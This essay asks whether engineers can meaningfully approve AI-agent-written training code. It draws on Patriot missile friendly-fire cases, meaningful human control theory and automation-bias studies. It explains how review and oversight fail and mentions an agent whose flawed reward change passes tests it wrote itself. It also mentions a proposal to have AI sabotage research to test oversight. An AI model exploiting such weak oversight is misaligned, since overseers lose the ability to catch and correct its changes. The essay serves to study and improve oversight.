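# Can humans meaningfully approve AI-written changes they cannot fully understand?

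## What approving a change to an AI system means

Approving a change means deciding that it may take effect, while having the power to refuse it. Software companies have long asked a second engineer to read and approve new code before it joins a product. At AI companies, the writer is now usually an AI agent, a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that line counts overstate productivity, but more lines still mean more work for the person who has to read them.

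Some AI-written code trains the next generation of models. People approve changes to it that they have not read in full or could not entirely follow. Whether their approval is meaningful depends on what they needed to understand and how often they would have refused a bad change.

### One change, from request to training run

Suppose a company is training a language model to solve mathematics problems. The *training code* gives the model problems, collects its answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call this process reinforcement learning and the scores the *reward signal*.

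The scores can come from a simple rule, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Many tasks have no correct answer to check against, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method, in which people look at pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training fits these scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Because the reward model learns only from these preferences, it would give confident mistakes high scores if the people comparing answers liked them.

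Engineers can also change the model's *architecture*, the design of its neural network's layers and the connections between them. This changes the network itself, unlike a new reward signal, which changes the direction in which training pushes the network.

In the invented case, the model writes several answers to each problem. An answer gets a positive score if it did better than the group's average and a negative score if it did worse, and that score applies to every token in the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore affects the model much more than an answer of 100. An engineer notices that long answers dominate the training and asks an agent to even out the influence of long and short answers. The agent rewrites the function that computes the training signal so that it divides each answer's score by the answer's length. The agent also adds tests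 and opens a *pull request*.

A pull request proposes merging a set of code changes into the main code. According to *About pull requests*, a help page from the widely used code-hosting service GitHub, the author describes the change, automated checks run, colleagues comment line by line, the author responds, and someone merges the request once it has the required reviews and passes its checks. In this example, the tests confirm that the function divides correctly and does not crash on an empty answer. Accuracy is unchanged at the end of a short trial run. A second engineer reads the description, looks over forty changed lines, sees that every check has passed, and approves. The next full training run uses the new signal.

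### Four things an approver may understand

One kind of understanding is knowing what the lines do. These lines divide a score by a token count, as anyone who reads the programming language can establish. The traditional standard for sign-off requires this kind of understanding. Google's guide for code reviewers tells them to generally look at every line and to "be sure that you understand what all the code is doing". It says a reviewer who finds the code too hard to read should tell the developer and wait for a clarification.

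The reason for choosing the design is a separate matter. The reason given in the request is that long answers have too much influence on training, and a reviewer who knows this can dispute it. In the standard derivation of these training methods, every token carries the full score and long answers should have more influence, so the agent has corrected something that was not an error.

The change also affects how the trained model will behave. Suppose a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one scores −1. After the change, a wrong answer of 100 tokens takes a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens takes a penalty of 0.001 per token, ten times less. Over many updates, this pushes the model to ramble when it is wrong. Training also favors short correct answers, because they earn more per token. The agent's tests don't check for these effects, and nothing in the forty lines mentions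 them.

Human programmers have made the same mistake. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the division by length in GRPO, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They also found it in all five open-source codebases they list for PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't include it. In these cases the division is in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, rather than in the score, but it has the effect described above. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from an earlier phase of training, in which every stretch of text has the same length and dividing by it does no harm. Meanwhile, researchers saw answers grow longer during training and often took this as a sign of better reasoning.

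Liu and colleagues then removed the division, along with a second scaling term, and trained a small model on competition mathematics. Its wrong answers were substantially shorter, and its reasoning performance did not drop. The flaw does not explain all of the growth in length, because answers also lengthened in the corrected runs while the reward was rising. Still, the division had been in public code where any reviewer could read it, and people had mistaken its effect on the trained models for a success.

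The remaining question is why the trained model will behave as it does. The arithmetic of penalties explains a tendency to ramble, but not which of the network's internal numbers shift to produce the rambling, or why it appears on some problems and not others. Nobody fully understands this, even for changes that people designed. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tested a modified layer for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In the new layer, one transformed copy of the input gates another by multiplying it. The modified models did better on many language tests. Shazeer offered no explanation and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". The design spread widely, but *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for its success as poorly understood, and tries to supply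 some of them.

Requiring approvers to explain the causes of a model's behaviour would therefore block nearly every change, whoever wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine developers orally on their own work, but even it exempts the root causes of model behaviour. The dispute is about the other three: the lines, the reasons for the design, and the foreseeable results.

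### Too much to read, or too hard to follow

A reviewer can fail to understand a change because there is too much of it. Someone who could understand a 1,000-line pull request in an afternoon still could not understand forty of them in a day. A reviewer can also fail because the change is too hard for them, however much time they have.

Research on *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising systems whose work the supervisor could not judge unaided, grew out of concern that AI work would become too difficult for people. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work will overwhelm human oversight long before the work exceeds expert understanding. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company in that position can increase its review capacity or let changes bypass human review.

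More reviewers, slower merging, and close reading of a random sample can each help when there are too many changes to review. They do little when the changes are too hard to understand, since five people who cannot follow an argument are in much the same position as one. In that case the approver needs some other ground for confidence, such as an experiment or a proof.

The division by length doesn't fit either description neatly. The change was short and easy to read, but its consequence was hard to foresee. A reviewer can follow every line of a change without being able to predict its results, and may not notice that they can't. A heavy workload makes this worse, because someone with thirty requests waiting is unlikely to stop and work out how dividing by length affects wrong answers.

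### What a sign-off is worth

An approval is *substantive* if the approver would probably have withheld it had the change been seriously flawed. It is *nominal*, or a rubber stamp, if the approver approves sound and flawed changes at nearly the same rate. Both definitions concern how well the approver distinguishes sound changes from flawed ones, not whether the approver understands them. A single approval is not enough to show how well the approver does this.

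The idea has a basis in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs. It separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can detect errors, from *response bias*, how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. A reviewer who becomes stricter about every output has changed only their response bias.

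Suppose AI agents propose 10,000 changes, of which 200 (2%) have a serious flaw, and reviewers approve 9,604 (98%) of the 9,800 sound ones. How much their approval adds then depends on how many of the 200 flawed changes they also approve.

| Flawed changes approved | Flawed changes merged | Flaws among merged changes | Flaws among refused changes | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 196 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
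| 90% | 180 | 1.8% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| 30% | 60 | 0.6% | 41.7% | 96.6% |

If reviewers approve flawed and sound changes equally often, a merged change is as likely to be flawed as a proposed one, so approval carries no information. Approving 90% of the flawed changes is barely better, but approving only 30% keeps out more than two thirds of them.

In general, the odds that an approved change is flawed equal the odds before review times the ratio of the share of flawed changes approved to the share of sound changes approved. This ratio is 0.92 in the 90% case and 0.31 in the 30% case. For a reviewer who rejects half of all changes at random, the ratio is 1, so flawed changes still make up 2% of those approved.

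It is hard to monitor reviewers using only their overall approval rates, shown in the last column of the table. The rates for the useless reviewer and the useful one differ by less than one and a half percentage points because flawed changes are rare. A high approval rate may mean that the reviewers are not paying attention or that the changes are good.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests and found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of human-written requests fell. This looks like a drift towards nominal approval, but the figures do not include how many of the approved changes were flawed, which is needed to calculate the multiplier.

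To get that number, someone has to know where the flaws are. Bodkin and colleagues describe two proposals by Chan and colleagues that would help. In one, a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research process and records whether its oversight catches the sabotage. In the other, the company traces known defects back to the review each one received, which works only for flaws that have already been discovered.

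The table also treats all flaws alike. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. By that measure, a reviewer who catches dozens of small bugs but misses one corrupted reward signal may have achieved very little. They add that an overseer must understand enough to see when to step in and have enough control to do so. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. Habit can also weaken approval. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, pushes the multiplier towards 1 even when the reviewer has full power to refuse.

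### Approval as a safeguard

Proposals for keeping AI development safe often rely on human approval. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would bar AI systems from replicating or upgrading themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", and the same rule would apply to creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and other countries. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* by the research organisation FAR.AI.

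An agent that rewrites the reward signal for its own successor falls within the spirit of that rule, and an engineer who clicks "approve" has given explicit approval. But the signatories did not specify what the approver must know, or how reliably the approver must refuse bad changes. A company whose reviewers approve nine out of ten flawed changes could claim to comply, though the rule would then provide very little protection. As agents do more of the work, humans provide less of the "assistance", and the protection depends more on their approval. The debate over autonomous weapons has produced a more demanding standard, *meaningful human control*, which holds that a system's actions should respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands them.

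Bodkin and colleagues hold that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". The opposing view is that good enough evidence can replace comprehension, because an approver who relies on sound tests or proofs will still reject flawed changes. IDAIS leaves room for this view by also asking developers to show that their systems will not cross the red lines, "such as through rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Bodkin and colleagues leave some room for it too, since they would require human oversight until someone produces a strong *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe without that oversight.

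In the invented case, the evidence was a trial run that measured accuracy and missed the flaw. A graph of the length of wrong answers would have revealed the flaw even to a reviewer who had never worked through the penalties, but someone would first have had to suspect that length mattered.

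## Patriot missile crews and the idea of meaningful human control

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen with Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. Both times, the software falsely reported an incoming missile. The operators could have stopped the launch, but they had very little information to help them decide whether to do so.

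How much Patriot crews had to decide depended on the system's mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so doing nothing counts as approval. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely.

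### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings. A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

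The symbol meant only that the track fitted the computer's criteria for such a missile. Those criteria covered many missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them too. The missing reply was also misleading, because the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen didn't know about.

The crew had few other ways to check. They had not received the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

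The board said the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points, but neither leaves time for much investigation. Holding fire might still have been enough, because the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

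### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. On standby, the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire. A Patriot missile still destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

Accounts of that launch differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) draws on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

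In Hawley's account, nobody meant to fire. Radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18. The director had either not known or not remembered that the order would cause a launch.

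The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. Two batteries could report the same nonexistent missile because their radars were interfering with each other. A code reviewer has a similar problem when an AI agent writes both a change and the tests for it. If the agent misunderstands the task, its tests can repeat the mistake, so the faulty code passes them.

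### Training and trust

The UK board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. According to a US Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the officers' skills in following the wider air situation.

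At the request of the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, Hawley investigated how the Army had got into this position. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not include the warnings. The Army's own inquiry criticised that training for "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley diagnosed automation bias, which researchers have also found in pilots and radiologists, but he warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army taught them.

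Trusting every alarm works badly when real threats are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the war, against some 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, and a crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong more than half the time. The same crew would nearly always have been right during a mass missile attack, and the Board thought the largely automatic design suited that kind of war.

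The Board wanted operators to have more control. But *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to reduce the risk substantially, and that the remedy was to change how the Army bought and developed the software. The Tornado case supports a view between these two. A better crew might well have fired after seeing the same screen, but the right codes or a working data link could have given an ordinary crew a reason to wait.

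Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. In the terms used for code review, such a crew's approval is nominal, because they would fire whether the system's classification was right or wrong. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017, however, Hawley still reported similar errors in tests that departed from the script. After trials of one later software version, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training.

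### Where the phrase came from

By 2013 the British government was assuring Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British weapons-policy campaign group Article 36, argued that this promised little, because a human would set some of the mission for even a fully autonomous weapon. It asked for *meaningful* human control over each attack. The operator would need adequate information about the target area, why the system had suggested a target, and the likely effects. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people responsible would have to answer for the result.

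The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado actively chose to fire, but had far too little information. Article 36 (2016) later addressed such cases, arguing that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without clarity or awareness, is not exercising control in any substantive sense.

Article 36's concern about individual attacks also applies to code review. It worried that a commander might authorise one broad mission and leave the machine to carry out many attacks, each of which needed its own judgement. An engineer who approves an agent's plan to "improve training stability" and lets it merge whatever follows has approved the aim without judging the changes. The original approval covers less of the agent's work as the agent is able to do more before the next review.

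### Tracking and tracing

The campaigners had not said what makes control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drew on the philosophy of free will to answer this. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for human control of a machine.

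*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. If there is a good reason for it to act differently, it should do so, and its designers should be able to demonstrate this. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

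The Tornado was friendly, which was a decisive reason not to fire, but neither the software nor the crew responded to it, so tracking failed. Tracing is harder to assess because some testers and engineers knew that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crew who had to answer for the launch did not.

For training code, tracking depends on what the change does to the trained model. In the mathematics example, the engineer had good reason to object to a model that rambles when it is wrong, but nothing in the process responded to that reason.

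Tracking can still hold when the approver does not understand a change, because it depends on the system's behaviour rather than anyone's understanding of it. If the company blocked any change that made wrong answers longer, the process would respond to the engineer's reason whether or not anyone had understood the code. The approver would still need evidence that the measurements worked.

AI authorship weakens tracing more. If an approver doesn't quite follow a change written by a human engineer, the engineer can usually still explain it. An agent's change may have no such author, and the approver may be the last person who could have understood it. Tracing fails if the approver doesn't understand the change and nobody else has studied it.

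One could object that this standard is too strict. A commander can understand what a missile does without reading its guidance software, and an approver might understand an AI-written change well enough by knowing its measured effects and the agent's usual mistakes. Tracing seems to allow this, since it concerns capabilities and effects and does not mention lines of code. But such knowledge covers only effects that someone has measured or foreseen, and nobody had measured or foreseen the rambling.

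Santoni de Sio later widened the account with Giulio Mecacci. *An absurdist ethics of AI* explains that their "system" includes the machine and the developers, companies and officials around it. On this view, a company's testing and deadlines matter as much as the person who clicks "approve". This describes the Patriot cases more fairly, since their causes ranged from software design to missing radios. But it could also make responsibility easier to avoid, because each contributor can blame the others.

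### What an effective overseer needs

While tracking and tracing describe the whole arrangement, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) ask what the individual overseer needs in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The question is practical because some laws now require human oversight. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that the overseer must have enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

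| Condition | The crew that shot down the Tornado | Someone approving training code that is beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Could hold fire, within a minute at most | Met if they can refuse the change or stop the training run |
| Access to the relevant facts | Had a wrong classification, a missing reply and little else | Fails if they rely on reading the code; experiments can restore part of it |
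| Self-control | Able to act on their own judgement, but drilled to act fast | Can be met; fatigue and a long queue weaken it |
| Fitting intentions | Meant to protect themselves and the troops | Can be met; pressure to merge quickly works against it |

Difficulty directly removes only one of the four, access to the facts, but the others are much less useful without it. A reviewer with full authority, plenty of time and the best intentions still has no way to tell which changes to refuse. They could refuse everything they don't understand, which would block many sound changes along with the flawed ones. Or they could approve whatever passes the tests, without using any judgment of their own.

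An approver can have access to the facts without understanding the code. The Patriot crew needed to know that the classification software sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles, but not how it worked, and they needed another source of information about the sky. The equivalents for an approver are a record of the agent's past errors and a test that someone other than the agent designed. Both would help the approver tell a bad change from a good one, even though neither makes the change comprehensible.

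The approver can also wait more safely than the crew could. If the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them, but holding back a code change for a day usually does no harm beyond the delay. An AI company therefore has much less excuse for an approval process that leaves no time to examine the change.

### Who takes the blame

An approver can also be useful to an organisation as somebody to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, much of the public criticism fell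 on the operators or pilots.

The tactical director in the F/A-18 case was nearly in this position. An Army board recommended officially reprimanding the director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and a product of hindsight, since the crews had acted as their training and commanders encouraged them to. Central Command eventually decided not to discipline anyone, although its inquiry had found that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

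The Navy was harsher in 2017, after the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned across the path of an oil tanker and ten sailors died. Investigators found that the ship's touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely. *Machine Failing* recounts that the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while the officials and organisations responsible for the software faced no such consequences.

An engineer who approves AI-written code could easily end up in the same position. If a training run goes wrong, an investigation would naturally start with the approver. The record of the pull request shows who approved it and when, but not how many other requests were waiting or whether anyone could have foreseen the problem from the code.

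Sterz and colleagues offer a way to judge whether such blame is fair. They argue that an overseer with enough power, access to the facts and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An approver who could not have learned what a change would do lacks access to the facts, and so is not fully responsible for its effect. But someone who signs without understanding, when they could have asked for another experiment, is to blame for not bothering to ask. If their manager expected forty approvals a day, more of the blame belongs to the manager.

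The opposite failure is when nobody answers for the harm, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*. The Tornado case came close to this. US investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed contributory factors in the software, training, rules and aircraft, but did not identify one person whose decision explained the deaths.

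### Is the standard too vague?

Critics have long complained that "meaningful" could mean almost anything. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to use the phrase without saying whether the control was over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that there is still no universally accepted definition, which makes the idea hard to use in policy or law. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, also from 2025, calls the concept relatively vague and contested among lawyers, and credits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven with a more detailed theory.

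Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, but their theory leaves open whose reasons those are. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of physicians, observes that tracking therefore requires first settling which norms and values the system should follow. A change that shortens a model's answers might please the team paying for computing power but annoy users who want a full explanation, and the theory can't settle that disagreement for a reviewer.

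Vague requirements for human control have practical consequences. Air and missile defence systems such as Patriot had operated for roughly 20 years under a US requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term, and in his experience developers and commanders felt they had met the requirement even when it meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

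Article 36 replied to critics that the word "meaningful" was a placeholder, meant to start a negotiation about what control requires. Replacing it with "appropriate" or "effective" would leave the same question open. That is a fair defence of a campaign slogan, but a company writing a review policy needs to know what control requires.

In recent work, Liu and Xu propose varying human involvement with risk, leaving routine tasks to AI, requiring human supervision for moderate risks, and reserving high-risk decisions for people. Their proposal doesn't specify what those people must know. The oral examinations that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in 2026 would be one way to check what reviewers know, and therefore whether the tracing condition is met. A company could also test its oversight by planting flaws in changes and counting how many its reviewers reject.

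Patriot's developers could have run a test of that kind. They knew the system misclassified some of what it tracked, and they assumed its operators would make up for it. According to Hawley, nobody tested that assumption before the war.

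## Pilots, radiologists and the habit of accepting a machine's answer

Psychologists had tested a similar assumption before the war. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether people who monitor an automated aid notice when it goes wrong. Eighty students flew a simple simulator for eight sessions of about eight minutes each. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and the map were always right, as Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

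The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Missing an event because the aid did not announce it is an *omission error*. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Following a wrong instruction when other evidence contradicts it is a *commission error*. The aided students did this 65% of the time, though they only had to look at another part of the screen to check an instruction. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

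The aid still helped on average. Students who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for the others. But they were poor at filtering its instructions. They responded correctly to 94% of the events it handled properly and obeyed 65% of its wrong instructions. The ratio of the second rate to the first, the measure used earlier for code review, is 0.69, so the odds that an instruction was wrong were just under a third lower once a student had accepted it.

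The students obeyed the aid even though they underrated its accuracy. On average they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much trust doesn't explain their obedience well. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots did no better in a more realistic test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. They then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots describing their decisions were also likely to "remember"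 expected signs that had not been there. An engineer's honest memory of checking a change is therefore weak evidence that the check happened.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) tested whether bad advice sways radiologists, who, unlike students, have spent years learning to judge images for themselves. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

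| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate, and only the wrong suggestions revealed how much experience mattered.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these percentages directly to practice, because the readers were responding to supposed AI advice and not to a working product. Experience also sometimes gives fuller protection. In another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, including some in which an AI system had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced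 readers rated 19 of 30 readings of those scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

### Trials with language models

The mammography suggestions were ratings without explanations. A language model can also give reasons, cite sources and answer questions, which might make its errors easier to spot or more persuasive. Trials from 2025 and 2026 show the same habit of accepting wrong answers, though usually in a milder form than among the radiologists.

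One trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had just completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. That average covers all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably larger.

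*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined when doctors defer to a language model. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the model's answer with its cited sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

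When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time, so these doctors were not following the model blindly. They resisted its wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when no cited source seemed to support it, but in only eight of 23 when at least one seemed to. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so some of the wrong answers that seemed supported may have been more plausible anyway. Still, the doctors looked at the evidence, as a good reviewer should, and went wrong by misjudging it. A reviewer who sees that an agent's change has passed the agent's own tests could make the same mistake.

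The best counter-evidence comes from a trial of a specialised image model. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI assistance. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. That is much better than the mammography result. But the pathologists did not necessarily reject the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without help.

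A doctor who resists most wrong advice may also reject some good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomized trials in which doctors using GPT-4 did not outperform the model working alone. Since the doctors' judgment added no measurable benefit on average, having them check the model's answers is justified only if they catch the most harmful errors or if someone needs to be answerable for the decision.

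### When flaws are rare

The models in these trials were weaker than those of late 2026. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but when mistakes are rarer, people find a smaller share of them. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used an artificial baggage-screening task to show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets missed rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. This can happen partly because people get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too soon. But the effect persisted when experimenters made people wait before answering, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Searchers may also give up earlier,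 demand more evidence before calling something a target, or look in the wrong places. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

Expertise does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that mammography readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. One of the researchers wrote in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect, so telling yourself that the search is important does not help much.

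The effect also depends on how common each target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who finds ordinary bugs every day but has never seen a corrupted reward signal could likewise be very bad at finding one.

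Suppose reviewers caught flaws at the same rates as those players caught illegal items. If 120 of 10,000 changes had a certain flaw, the reviewers would catch 110 and merge about 10. If the agents then improved until only 12 of 10,000 changes had it, the reviewers would catch about three and merge about nine. The agents would introduce the flaw a tenth as often, but almost as many flaws would reach the product.

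Reading code differs from searching a picture, so the numbers for code review could be quite different. A reviewer can run the code and ask questions, but often doesn't know what the flaw would look like. Still, the direction of the effect is a problem for any company that expects human review to become a stronger safeguard as its agents improve. Reviewers who approve nearly everything because nearly everything is sound are working in the conditions that make people miss flaws. The rise in approval rates among experienced reviewers of agents' work, described earlier, is consistent with this, but better agents could also explain it.

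### Losing the ability to check

An attentive reviewer also needs the skill to recognise a flaw. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice that maintains this skill. The more a system does, the less its operators know about the current situation and the less able they are to take over. Because the system hands over only when something unusual has happened, they are poorly prepared for the situations in which they are most needed.

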